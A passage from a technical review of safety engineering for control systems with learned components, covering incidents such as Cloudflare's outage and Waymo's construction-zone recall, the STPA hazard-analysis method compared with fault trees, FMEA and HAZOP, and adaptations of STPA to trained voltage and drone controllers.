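The fault was hard to diagnose because the network kept recovering. The database change was still in progress, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which machine ran the query. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack, and a coincidental failure of the company's separately hosted status page made this seem more likely. They restored most traffic after about three hours by putting back an earlier file, and everything was working again by 17:06, nearly six hours after the trouble began. The company doesn't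 give the number of affected users but calls the outage its worst since 2019.

The outage would therefore not have happened without a learned component, but the model's predictions did not cause it. Conventional code built the file, distributed it and crashed. Cloudflare now plans to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks user input, and to add more switches for turning features off across the network.

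### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo's cars carry passengers, but their driving task is close to that of an autonomous lorry. In April and May 2026, several of them drove into freeway construction zones, according to Waymo's report to the US road-safety regulator (Washington Times, 2026). One case occurred near Phoenix on 11 April, and five more occurred on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a lane closure.

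Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. The defect may affect 3,871 vehicles, according to the regulator's letter (NHTSA, 2026). According to Waymo's description in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the car may give too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, fail to recognise the construction zone, or both.

These explanations imply different faults. If the car does not recognise the zone, its process model is wrong. If it recognises the zone but gives another hazard priority, its process model may be right, but it chooses the wrong command. Such driving software uses trained networks at least to recognise objects, but engineers can either write its priorities by hand or train them. The description does not identify which part was at fault, so the incident cannot confidently be attributed to learning.

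The description also mentions no independent protection that stopped the cars. A simple emergency brake that reacts to obstacles might not have helped, because a closed lane may be empty for a long way. The lane is hazardous because there may be workers or machinery further on.

Other recalls illustrate faults in the command itself. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detects a lane that may be flooded too deeply to cross but only slows down, so better recognition alone would not fix the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a car that stops for a school bus and then sets off again before the bus has finished signalling.

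### Patterns that occur without learning

For each incident, the table lists one assumption behind a harmful command, or behind a decision to allow one, alongside the actual situation. Most incidents involved several such assumptions.

| Incident | Assumption | Actual situation | Learned part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2019 | A fast change in frequency means the generator is cut off from the grid | The grid was intact but short of power | None described |
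| Iberia, 2025 | Reactive power can follow a plant's output | The voltage was rising and the grid needed more absorption | None described |
| Rogers, 2022 | Five successful phases make the sixth low-risk | The sixth phase removed an essential filter | None described |
| Optus, 2023 | An overloaded router should isolate itself | About 90 routers had the same overload | None described |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | The model's input file never has more than 200 features | A database change had duplicated entries | Bot-scoring model |
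| Waymo, 2026 | The lane is open, or another hazard matters more | The lane was closed for construction | Unclear which part was at fault |

A trained network would not automatically correct these assumptions. For instance, if a small generator's relay measures only the local frequency, isolation from the grid and a power shortage can produce similar readings, whatever algorithm processes them. Better sensors or a signal from the grid operator might help more than a more sophisticated controller.

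Protective systems caused or worsened several of the losses. The British relays and the Optus routers worked as set, and the stranded trains had settings that their operators considered compatible with the railway standards. In each case the designers had considered the danger to one device or local network but had given too little weight to what would happen if many devices acted at once. This matters for learned controllers because engineers often propose to put conventional safeguards around them, and a safeguard that can safely switch off one controller could still cause a blackout if it switched off a thousand.

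Conventional control systems can also have hidden behaviour. Optus did not know about the limits in its routers. Ofgem found that some small generators may have had manufacturers' settings that neither their owners nor the local network companies could see. It also found that the system operator had a limited understanding of Hornsea's control system before allowing the wind farm to connect. An engineer who finds a hidden limit can read its value and change it, but the owner of a trained neural network can see all its parameters and still be unable to tell from them what the network will do.

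Conventional models, built without machine learning, can also go out of date. Britain's system operator used a model to estimate how much customers' own machinery would slow the fall in frequency after a loss of supply. It had built the model from eight events in 2016 and 2017, when demand and stored energy were higher. Ofgem, the regulator, wanted a much larger and more recent sample, continuous updates and an adequate margin for error. These are the standard remedies for distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a model's data and those in which it is used.

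### What the learned components changed

Two incidents are too few to establish a pattern for learned components, but they do suggest some differences.

A learned model usually needs a steady supply of data, and the software that provides it becomes part of the control system. At Cloudflare, this software sent data to every machine within minutes, and a file that was supposed to contain only data could stop traffic. An operator might roll out new router software to a few sites first and watch for problems, but treat a new data file or a retrained model as less risky, although either can change behaviour everywhere at once. Trane's learned chiller controller received new networks every day, so a similar process could have delivered a bad update there.

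Another difference is that a driverless car has to recognise a closed lane from signs and cones whose layout varies from site to site. Nobody can write a complete rule for this, so developers train networks to do it. The lack of a rule also makes errors harder to define. A conventional relay compares a measured voltage with a number, and an investigator can usually establish whether the number was wrong. For the car, there may be no exact boundary between the layouts it recognises and those it misses.

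The seven cars in the Bay Area all made the same kind of mistake on the same day. Conventional controllers with identical settings can also make the same mistake together, as the Optus routers did, so training is not the cause of the repetition. But a company that runs one learned driver in thousands of vehicles has a strong reason to keep every copy identical, because that makes testing and updating easier. An error then affects the whole fleet until the company finds a fix.

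The six incidents did not include some of the problems that people most often expect from learned controllers, such as a program that exploits a loophole in its reward or gets worse as it continues to train. Luo and colleagues found comparable problems in their chiller experiments, where the networks ignored proposed settings and the program compensated for a faulty thermometer. They found these problems during development or close supervision, before either could cause a public incident.

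### Why are there so few recorded cases?

The simplest explanation for the absence of incidents is that few learned controllers have had the authority to cause a large loss. Grid operators mostly use learning for forecasts and advice, and the learned cooling systems with direct control operate within conventional limits. With so little exposure, the absence of incidents is weak evidence of safety. Suppose that 20 learned controllers had each run for five years, and that each had a dangerous failure once in 100 years on average, a rate within the SIL 1 band. The chance of no failures at all would still be 37%.

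Poor reporting probably also hides cases. Official investigations usually follow large losses, and the European panel's legal mandate covers only major grid incidents. A learned controller may leave no public trace if it gives a bad command and then hands over safely to a conventional one, or if it wastes energy or delays parcels inside a company's own site. Waymo's errors are on record because US law provides for public recall notices, and Cloudflare's because the company chose to publish a detailed account on the day of the outage.

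Even large investigations have gaps. After the British power cut, local network companies had such limited data on small generators that Ofgem could not establish the exact causes and timeline. The Iberian panel could not explain some disconnections because fault records were missing, according to pv magazine, and two inverter manufacturers supplied summary data only voluntarily. The public version of the Rogers review leaves out the number of emergency calls that got through and many technical details.

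An investigator may also have no reason to record whether a component was learned. The regulator's letter about Waymo's construction-zone recall classifies the component as self-driving software and does not distinguish trained networks from written rules. A grid investigation could likewise list an inverter with a learned voltage controller only as an inverter that disconnected. If the owner did not know about the learned controller, as happened with some of the settings in Britain, the investigators might never find out. They would need records of which model version was running, what measurements it received and what command it issued, and the manufacturer would have to already be storing them when the incident occurred.

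## How does STPA work, and does it find more than older methods?

Engineers who use STPA start from the losses they want to prevent, look for commands that could lead to them, and then work out why a controller might give those commands. STPA suits the analysis of accidents in which every part works as designed. The evidence that it finds more than older methods is weaker than its developers suggest. In a controlled experiment, students found more software safety requirements with STPA but took longer. In a case study on a car's collision-avoidance system, STPA and an older method produced similar results.

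### Accidents as failures of control

Older hazard analysis methods mostly treat an accident as a chain of failures. Leveson and Thomas give the example of a pressurised tank. Moisture gets in, the metal corrodes and weakens, the tank bursts, and flying fragments injure someone. An engineer can estimate how likely each link is and break the chain at any of them, for instance with thicker metal or a barrier around the tank.

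This approach works if each part behaves the same way in the system as it does alone, and if the parts affect each other only in simple, direct ways. Feedback loops break that assumption. On a feeder, the inverter's command changes the voltage, which changes the next command, so testing the sensor and the inverter separately does little to show how the loop will behave.

Leveson and Thomas also describe a case from the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferry's motion triggered the devices, which disabled the cars during the crossing even though no part of any car had failed. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

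STPA rests on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, safety depends on controllers enforcing constraints such as "the voltage must stay within limits". The controllers can be programs, people or organisations. An accident happens when they fail to enforce a constraint, which can be because a component breaks, a controller's model of the process is wrong, feedback is missing, or two controllers work against each other.

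A flight simulator at the University of Graz shows how missing feedback can look like a component failure. Pilots kept breaking its pedals, although the same pedals held up in the real aircraft. The simulator's software did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Stronger pedals might have withstood the extra braking, but adding the dip to the software would remove its cause.

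### The four steps on a feeder

*Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps: define the losses and hazards, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. The feeder that Smith and colleagues analysed is a good example because its controller is conventional. A program in each building's energy management system sets the solar inverter's reactive power with a droop curve. Their analysis used an extension of STPA that also covers cyber-attacks, but the basic steps are the same.

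They began with five losses and linked each hazard to the losses it could cause.

| Hazard | Possible losses |
|---|---|
| Over-voltage | Equipment damage, grid instability |
| Under-voltage | Interrupted supply, loss of service |
| Voltage oscillation | Equipment damage, grid instability |
| Suboptimal operation | Financial loss |
| Inability to control | Equipment damage, interrupted supply, loss of service |

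"Inability to control" is arguably a cause rather than a hazard, because an uncontrolled feeder may stay within its limits on a mild day. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, such as "the system should not create voltage oscillations."

The second step is to draw a diagram of what each controller commands and what feedback it receives. This feeder has three kinds of control loop. Each building's controller runs its inverter, equipment in the substation adjusts the voltage of the whole line, and the substation can also signal buildings to feed in less power. All three act on the same voltage, so one can cancel or exaggerate another's correction, which a diagram of the inverter alone would not show.

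Engineers can start with a coarse diagram and add detail later. Thomas first draws a driverless car as a single box beneath its safety drivers and managers. Later versions show the car's sensors and software, and then divide the software into perception, prediction and planning.

In the third step, the engineers take each command in the diagram and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

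- The controller does not give the command when the system needs it.
- The controller gives it when it does harm.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

Thomas writes each unsafe control action as a sentence that names the controller, the type of error, the command and the context, and links it to a hazard. The context is essential because absorbing reactive power is correct at 255 volts but wrong at 205. The table applies this format to the command "absorb reactive power".

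| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The building controller does not command absorption while the voltage is above its upper limit | Over-voltage |
| Given | The building controller commands absorption while the voltage is near its lower limit | Under-voltage |
| Wrong time | The building controller commands absorption after the high voltage has already passed | Oscillation |
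| Wrong duration | The building controller keeps commanding absorption after clouds have cut solar output | Under-voltage |

Smith and colleagues identify the missing command and the late one. Their table covers five commands, from maximum injection to maximum absorption, and marks 7 of its 20 cells as hazardous. It has no column for duration, and none of its entries leads to under-voltage, although their list of hazards includes it. The two under-voltage rows above come from applying Thomas's four types to the same controller. Published tables are often extracts, so the full analysis may not have this gap, but the published table shows that a regular structure does not guarantee completeness.

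### Why would a controller give that command?

The fourth step is to explain how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a safe command might fail to take effect.

Thomas's general diagram of causes includes a wrong process model, a flawed control algorithm, faulty sensors, late or missing feedback, conflicting commands from another controller, and changes in the process over time. Smith and colleagues traced the late command to delayed readings. The sensors might send readings to the building's controller over a home wireless network, which could be slow because someone had chosen inadequate equipment or an attacker was jamming it.

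A simple model shows why a delay matters. Suppose that strong sun would push the voltage to 255 volts without any correction, and that the controller always uses the reading from one step earlier. If it corrects a volts for every volt above or below 230, then

V_next = 255 − a·(V_last − 230)

With a = 0.8, the voltage goes 255, 235, 251, 238, 248 and gradually settles near 244. With a = 1.2, it goes 255, 225, 261, 218, 270, and the swings keep growing until the inverter reaches its maximum output. If the controller had up-to-date readings and adjusted gradually, a = 1.2 would bring the voltage to about 241, which is closer to the nominal value, so an engineer could have a good reason to choose the steeper curve. The voltage would still oscillate, even though the sensor, link, program and inverter would all meet their specifications.

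In the other group of scenarios, the command is correct, but it may never arrive, or the inverter may fail to act on it or be unable to carry it out. An inverter's rating S limits active and reactive power together, so an inverter producing active power P has only √(S² − P²) left for reactive power. A 5-kilovolt-ampere inverter producing 4.9 kilowatts can therefore absorb only about 1 kilovar. This happens on the sunniest days, when the need to lower the voltage is greatest.

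Engineers can turn the unsafe control actions and scenarios into requirements. Thomas uses fixed patterns for this, such as "the controller shall provide command Y within F seconds of G". The following table shows one complete chain. The first four rows come from Smith and colleagues, and the last two apply Thomas's patterns to them.

| Stage | Feeder example |
|---|---|
| Loss | Grid instability |
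| Hazard | The voltage oscillates |
| Unsafe control action | The building controller changes the reactive-power set-point too late, after the voltage has moved |
| Loss scenario | A slow or jammed wireless link delays the voltage reading |
| Controller constraint | The controller must apply the new set-point within T seconds of the voltage change that requires it |
| Design requirement | Every reading carries a time stamp, and the controller makes smaller corrections when its newest reading is older than T |

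Each row refers to the one above it, so an engineer who wants to delete the time stamps can see which loss they help to prevent. Smith and colleagues suggest avoiding the wireless link or installing a system that detects attacks on it.

STPA cannot supply the value of T, but the delay tests that Smith and colleagues specified could help find it. Each test starts with normal voltages and no delay. The engineers then delay the readings at one or more buildings and change the local load, so that the controller has to choose a new set-point. They measure the voltage at every load and repeat the test with different delays and buildings, keeping the droop curve the same. The results would show which delays the feeder can tolerate, but only for that curve and that network.

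### The same feeder with fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down to combinations of causes. For example, over-voltage might require both the voltage correction and the protective relay to fail. The correction fails if the sensor, the link or the inverter does. With illustrative failure probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.002 for these three parts, the correction fails with a probability of about 0.013. If the relay fails independently with a probability of 0.005, both layers fail in about 0.0065% of cases.

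STPA produces no such figure. But the fault tree has an obvious place only for parts that fail. An analyst can add a box for "reading too old", but may have no sensible probability to put in it. It is even harder to add a steep droop curve that becomes unstable when combined with an acceptable delay.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. The analyst lists every component, the ways it can fail, and the effect of each failure. For the feeder, the list would include a sensor that reads too low and an inverter that shuts down. A thorough analyst would probably include a link that delivers readings late. The inverter with no spare capacity is easier to miss because it has not failed.

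A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a team exercise that originated in the chemical industry. The team combines guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late" with the quantities in a design. Combining "late" with "voltage reading" leads the team directly to the delay that Smith and colleagues found. As Leveson and Thomas note, HAZOP considers deviations from the intended design and not only failures, which makes it the closest of these methods to STPA. A HAZOP team may still look less closely at a set-point that matches a flawed design.

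A skilled analyst could find the delayed reading with any of the four methods. STPA's advantage is that analysts can find it by following the method's steps, without having to think of a failure first. Only evidence can show whether this makes a difference in practice.

### What have comparisons found?

Leveson and Thomas, both leading developers of STPA, write that in all evaluations so far it found every causal scenario that the traditional methods found and many more, and took much less time and money. They refer readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops for details of some of these evaluations. Independent studies have had more mixed results.

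In 2015, Asim Abdulkhaleq and Stefan Wagner published a controlled experiment in which 21 students applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA to a train-door controller, anti-lock brakes and a traffic collision-avoidance system. STPA was significantly more effective at identifying software safety requirements. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use, but STPA took more time. This supports the claim that STPA finds more and contradicts the claim that it takes less time, at least for beginners.

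Sardar Muhammad Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared FMEA with STPA on a car's forward collision-avoidance function and found that the two methods delivered similar results. One system is not enough to show whether STPA finds more than older methods in general, but collision avoidance depends heavily on software, so it should have favoured STPA.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the power industry, compared traditional and newer methods for digital controls in nuclear power plants. It concluded that no single method in its existing form could deal with all the hazards of such systems, and recommended combining two established methods instead of inventing another. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States then developed a procedure that uses STPA together with fault trees. Using both seems sensible because STPA can find unsafe commands that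 a fault tree would leave out, and a fault tree can show which combinations of failures deserve attention first.

*Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a set of slides that lists applications of STPA, describes EPRI's work on a reactor's high-pressure coolant injection as a blind study of which methods could identify an accident. Leveson and Thomas also write that in some cases only STPA found the cause of an accident that the analysts had not been told about. A blind test is valuable because it has a known answer, but the result depends on which accident the organisers choose. STPA would have an advantage if a software requirement caused the accident, but might not if the cause was a corroded pipe.

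Sandia researchers Rosewater and Williams (2015) also applied STPA to a grid battery in *Analyzing system safety in lithium-ion grid energy storage*. The battery was a small one for residential areas, with a capacity between 3 and 30 kilowatt-hours. They worked with the vendor to define three losses and trace them to six hazards, such as conditions that could make a cell overheat uncontrollably. They then examined in detail one control loop with four control actions, one each for the battery module, the battery's monitoring system, the energy management software and the inverter. They considered four types of error for each action, which gave 16 potentially unsafe control actions, and developed four of these into scenarios.

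One of their scenarios resembles the delay on the feeder. The monitoring system could report the highest cell voltage too late because of a slow filter, an overloaded processor or a full communication buffer. They also describe a software update that gives the energy management software the process model of a different type of battery. All the components would then work as designed, but the software could command an unsafe current.

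Rosewater and Williams list three ways to prevent this. The software could check the battery type with the monitoring system, a technician could be required to enter the battery's serial number, or the monitoring system could take over enforcing the limits. The last option changes the design so that a wrong model in the energy management software no longer creates the hazard.

They state in their abstract that STPA captured scenarios that a probabilistic risk assessment, which uses fault trees and estimates of likelihood, did not identify. But they report no such assessment of the same battery. They argue that one would generally leave out a scenario with no random failure. This is plausible, but it is an argument about the methods rather than a measured difference.

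In 2024, Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss described how Google's reliability engineers had used STPA on software that adjusts how much computing capacity each service may use. Wrong feedback about a service's needs could lead this software to take away capacity the service still required. Their account shows that engineers can use STPA on large software systems with little physical machinery. Google did not compare STPA with other methods, so the account is not evidence that FMEA or a fault tree would have missed the same problem.

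### Counting hazards without a complete list

In all these comparisons, researchers can count what each method found, but they cannot calculate what share of a system's true hazards that was, because nobody has a complete list of them.

A statistical method that biologists use to estimate animal populations can help estimate how many scenarios have been missed. If one team finds 40 scenarios, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the teams have found 50, so about ten are missing. But this assumes that the teams search independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Two teams of engineers with similar training will probably overlook the same things, so the true total would be higher.

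Counts also depend on how finely each method divides problems. An FMEA may have a single row for "voltage reading wrong", while STPA may have separate entries for readings that are missing, inaccurate, late or stuck. The separate entries are useful if they lead to different fixes, but the higher count means little if a single time stamp and plausibility check would deal with all four.

The skill of the analysts may matter as much as the method. Thomas's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, describes the application of STPA up to that time as "ad-hoc", without rigorous procedures. His later tutorial warns against running STPA without an expert facilitator and compares the role to leading a HAZOP, which takes years of experience. It quotes an estimate that only a third of otherwise qualified people make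 good HAZOP leaders.

If that is right, a comparison between an STPA expert and an average FMEA user reflects the analysts' skill as well as the methods. An experiment with students reduces this problem because nobody is an expert, but its results may not hold for professionals. A better test would give several experienced teams the same design, assign the methods at random, and have independent reviewers merge duplicate findings without knowing which method produced them. The reviewers could also check the findings against later incidents.

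For now, it is reasonable to believe that STPA helps engineers find problems with software, feedback and interactions, but it may miss some problems that other methods find. A utility that already has an FMEA of its inverters would therefore be unwise to discard it.

### Cost and missing probabilities

STPA can produce a lot of paperwork. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small system with five components and 20 control actions. Four types of error for each action give up to 80 unsafe control actions, and four kinds of scenario for each of those give up to 320 loss scenarios. If a team spent 15 minutes on each scenario, this step alone would take up to 80 hours of meetings.

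In Raeisdanaei and colleagues' example, the number of scenarios grows linearly, with at most 16 per control action, although they warn of exponential growth. The number of contexts, however, can grow exponentially. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the sun is shining or a neighbouring inverter is running, give 1,024 combinations. Engineers have to decide which of these matter, and if they choose poorly, they can miss a hazard even when they fill in the table carefully.

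The cost also depends on when the work happens. Rosewater and Williams note that STPA can begin while the design is still a concept and changes cost nothing. Moving the enforcement of current limits from one controller to another is easy at that stage but expensive once thousands of batteries are in service. Rosewater and Williams conclude that STPA may be more cost-effective than probabilistic assessment, but they leave the question to further research. The claim that STPA is much cheaper looks premature, given this open question and the slower work in the student experiment.

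STPA also gives no probabilities, which some of its supporters see as an advantage. Rosewater and Williams cite the Boeing 787's battery. Its designers had estimated that a cell would vent gas once in 10 million flight hours, partly because 14,000 similar cells had worked in industry without an incident. By the time of a fire in 2013, there had been two such events in 52,000 flight hours, nearly 400 times the estimated rate. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about one in 74,000.

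The calculation depended on the assumption that conditions in an aircraft would be no harsher on the cells than those in industry had been. A precise number can make people stop questioning such assumptions. Leveson and Thomas add that neither human decisions nor software errors behave like random events.

But engineers still have to decide what to fix first, and a list of 320 scenarios does not show whether a jammed wireless link is more likely than an inverter without spare capacity. Teams can rank scenarios by the severity of the loss, but this does not help when many of them end in the same blackout. IEC 61508 also sets numerical failure targets for safety functions. STPA can help an engineer discover that a feeder needs an over-voltage relay and define what the relay has to do, but the engineer needs another method to show that the relay fails on fewer than one in 100 demands.

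### Help from language models

Language models could do some of the routine writing in STPA. Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is much less capable than those available in late 2026. They gave it a diagram of an aircraft's wheel-braking system, lists of losses and hazards, and some worked examples from the handbook by Leveson and Thomas. The model generated 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios, and people familiar with STPA rated them.

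| Rating | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 39 | 49 |
| Correct but useless | 6 | 1 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 0 |

The unsafe control actions that the model generated look helpful. For example, the automatic brake controller might brake during take-off, or stop braking too early during landing.

The near-perfect score for loss scenarios is less convincing. The list of hazards for the aircraft's brakes included some from the handbook's other examples, such as a satellite that cannot collect scientific data. Of the 50 scenarios, 22 concerned these unrelated hazards, including a communication error on a satellite, and the reviewers rated all 22 as correct and useful. Without these, 27 useful scenarios remain. Some of the others, such as a structural failure of the wing that leads to loss of airframe integrity, do little more than restate the hazard.

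Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarise earlier studies that had worse results. In two of them, at most about half of the model's output was correct, and another found the results unreliable without human intervention. Newer models would probably make fewer obvious errors, but they would not fix a review process in which people approve a satellite fault as part of a brake analysis.

The test also measured only the quality of what the model produced, not how many important scenarios it missed or how much time the engineers saved after checking its output. The handbook's examples are public and may have been in the model's training data, so a new substation or warehouse would be a harder test.

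Language models may be more useful for checking an analysis than for writing one. Raeisdanaei and colleagues also asked the model which hazards could lead to which losses, using 75 hazard-loss pairs from five examples in the handbook. It found every link in the handbook and proposed some extra ones. Several of the extra links were wrong according to the handbook, but at least one looks like an omission from the handbook. In the radiation-therapy example, the handbook does not link unnecessary exposure of a non-patient to the loss "physical injury to a patient or nonpatient during treatment". An engineer can reject a wrong link in a minute, but a missing link could leave a hazard without a constraint.

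## What changes in STPA when the controller is learned?

Most of an STPA still works when a trained network replaces a written rule. Losses, hazards and unsafe control actions describe the system from outside, so engineers can state them without knowing how the controller chooses its commands. The last step, working out why the controller would give an unsafe command, is harder because engineers can't find the reason by inspecting the network. They have to examine its training or run tests. Several proposed adaptations of STPA help engineers decide what to test and where to put safeguards, but none can show that the list of causes is complete.

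### The feeder with a trained controller

Suppose a utility takes the feeder that Smith and colleagues analysed and replaces the droop curve in each building with a neural network trained in simulation. The losses and hazards stay the same, because a power cut harms customers whatever caused it. The control structure keeps its three loops. The engineers only need to add any new inputs, such as a neighbour's voltage or a weather forecast, which are further feedback that can be late or wrong.

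The unsafe control actions stay the same too, but an engineer can rule out fewer of them. A droop curve never absorbs reactive power when its voltage reading is low, so it can only do so at low voltage if the reading is wrong or out of date. A trained network might do it even with a correct reading. Smith and colleagues' table has no under-voltage entry, which does limited harm with a droop curve but could hide a danger with a network.

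How serious this is depends on the number of inputs. If the network takes only the local voltage, an engineer can plot its output at every tenth of a volt from 200 to 260 volts with 601 calculations. The networks in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (Cui, Li and Zhang, 2021) have outputs made of straight-line segments, and an engineer can find the slope of each segment by adding up some of the network's weights. Such a controller is almost as easy to read as a droop curve. An engineer could not plot the 195-input controller in Pan and colleagues' test problems this way.

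The analysis also depends on whether the process model is separate from the control algorithm. Luo and colleagues could check their chiller networks' predictions because a separate search chose the settings. A network that maps readings directly to a command has no separate predictions to check.

### Causes in the training

Many loss scenarios arise outside the neural network and do not change. The voltage reading can still arrive late, and the inverter can still have no spare capacity. If the neural network itself issues the unsafe command, the cause is often in the training data, the reward or the simulator.

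Training data can lack the variation that a network needs, as happened with Trane's chillers.

A reward can lead to unsafe commands even when training works as intended, because the total reward can be high despite a few bad moments. *SAVER* (2021) describes simulations, based on real load and solar data, of a voltage controller that adjusts its output every six seconds. Training found commands that maximised the reward, but unsafe voltage deviations still occurred in the tests.

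Some problems appear only when a particular reward is combined with a particular simulator. In *Efficient Learning of Voltage Control Strategies via Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a program decides how much load to disconnect so that the voltage recovers after a fault. The reward jumped suddenly near the required voltage, 95% of nominal. This did no harm when the program trained on the full simulator, but it badly disrupted learning on an approximate model of the grid. The researchers replaced the jump with a penalty that changes smoothly. A reviewer who looked at the reward and the approximate model separately could easily have approved both.

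The late voltage reading on the feeder shows how a gap in the simulator can produce an unsafe controller. A reward for staying close to 230 volts favours a steep response, which works well when readings are up to date but makes the voltage oscillate when they are late. If readings in the simulator always arrive without delay, training does not discourage the steep response. The resulting controller is unsafe on a feeder with slow readings, even though the reward is sensible and the training succeeds.

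The remedy is also harder to apply to a neural network. In a written rule, a programmer can add a line that makes smaller corrections when the newest reading is too old. Engineers using a neural network have to either train it on delayed readings and test whether it responds properly, or limit its corrections from outside the network.

| Cause | Feeder example | How engineers could look for it |
|---|---|---|
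| The data lack a condition | The records contain no evening with a line out of service | Compare conditions in service with the training records |
| The reward gives a hazard too little weight | A brief over-voltage barely changes the total score | Count violations of each limit separately from the reward |
| The simulator leaves out an effect | Readings always arrive at once | Repeat the tests with delayed readings |
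| Retraining changes the behaviour | A new version responds more steeply at 250 volts | Repeat all earlier tests on each version |

### Adding the training process to the control structure

In 2023, Yi Qi and colleagues reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts and proposed an extension, DeepSTPA, which adds the model's development, including its training data, to the control structure. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) similarly extends STPA from the operation of self-driving models to their whole lifecycle.

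On the feeder, the developers become controllers too. Their commands include choosing the training records, setting the reward and releasing a new version, and their feedback consists of test results and field reports. The four types of unsafe control action also apply to their commands.

| Type | Unsafe control action in the training process |
|---|---|
| Not given | The developers do not retrain the network after customers install many new solar panels |
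| Given | The developers release a version that responds too steeply for a feeder with slow readings |
| Wrong time | The developers release a new version before they finish the delay tests |
| Wrong duration | The developers let automatic retraining continue after a voltage sensor has become faulty |

This part of the analysis matters because serious failures can start outside the model, as Cloudflare's outage did. But standard STPA already treats people and organisations as controllers, so an experienced team could draw the same diagram without DeepSTPA, which is perhaps most useful as a reminder to do so.

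DeepSTPA also models each layer of a network separately to trace root causes. This seems less promising for a voltage controller, because its layers may not have distinct jobs an engineer could name. Adding the developers to the diagram can show how a bad network might end up controlling the feeder, but not which voltages will trigger a bad command.

### Safeguards around an unreliable model

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) treats the model as an unreliable component and uses STPA to design safeguards for the system around it, mostly without addressing why the model makes mistakes.

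Their example is a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. With help from GPT-4o, they listed 20 groups of people with a stake in it, 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Listing the hazards with the language model took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. For each remaining hazard, they looked for ways to prevent it, make it less likely, stop it from leading to a loss, or make the loss less severe. This produced 10 to 15 ideas per hazard, so the full list would contain at least 500.

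They then used STPA to check the new safeguards. One was a dashboard for monitoring the assistant, but nothing in the design ensured that anyone would look at it regularly or keep responding after many false alarms. They added automatic alerts, a process for reducing false alarms and a monthly check that the operator was still doing the job. They also examined the decision to upgrade the language model and found that data scientists might trust a new version without testing how it works with the rest of the system. A utility that receives a new version of its voltage controller faces the same risk.

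Hong and colleagues found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable without software support. They also used "hazard" very broadly. One of their 50 hazards is the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing safeguard. The list included a serious hazard, that the assistant might recommend trails in dangerous conditions, but the three hazards they worked through concerned personalisation, monitoring and consent. The example therefore gives little evidence about how well the method handles physical danger.

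On a feeder, treating the model as unreliable means assuming that it could command maximum absorption when the voltage is already low. The feeder may tolerate this if the inverter is small. But if the feeder depends on its inverters to keep the voltage within limits, engineers can't show that the voltage will be safe while assuming that the model could issue any command.

### Perturbation tests on a drone

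In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) look for loss scenarios by experiment. They define losses and hazards in the usual way and train the network on the whole task. They then divide the task into phases and test the network on each one separately, without trying to divide the network itself into parts. Next, they disturb the simulation, for example with sensor noise, slow motors or wind, and look for conditions in which the network fails. The results help them set operating limits and decide how to retrain the network.

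They tried this on a simulated small drone that delivers packages in a forest. It had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles and deliver the package within half a metre of the target. After 20 million training steps, they divided the flight into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, but they report detailed results only for obstacle avoidance. In this test, the drone had to fly from one side of an obstacle to a point on the other. The table shows the results of 20 runs for each condition.

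| Obstacle | Wind speed (metres per second) | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 | 95% |
| One tree | 9 | 55% |
| One tree | 18 | 40% |
| Three trees | 0 | 90% |

The most useful finding is that, with one tree and no wind, the drone reached the other side every time but still broke the 0.25-metre limit. The study defines this as a hazard even if the drone hits nothing, and the success rate alone would not have shown it.

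Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training conditions, with wind of up to 4.5 metres per second. This is hard to reconcile with their results, in which the drone broke the separation limit in still air and failed one run in 20 at 4.5 metres per second.

The study attributes most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong, which describes the unsafe control action but does not explain it. It also suggests that the network had too little experience of wind, a plausible cause that retraining could test. The study added 3 million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but reports no results after retraining. It therefore shows that perturbation tests can find dangerous conditions, but not that the method identifies the right cause or leads to a successful fix.

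The tests also lack a comparison with a conventional controller in the same wind, which would have helped to separate faults in the network from the drone's physical limits. The strongest wind was faster than the drone's speed limit of 15 metres per second, so even an ideal controller might have failed in it. Twenty runs are far too few to show that failures are rare.

### What carries over to a feeder

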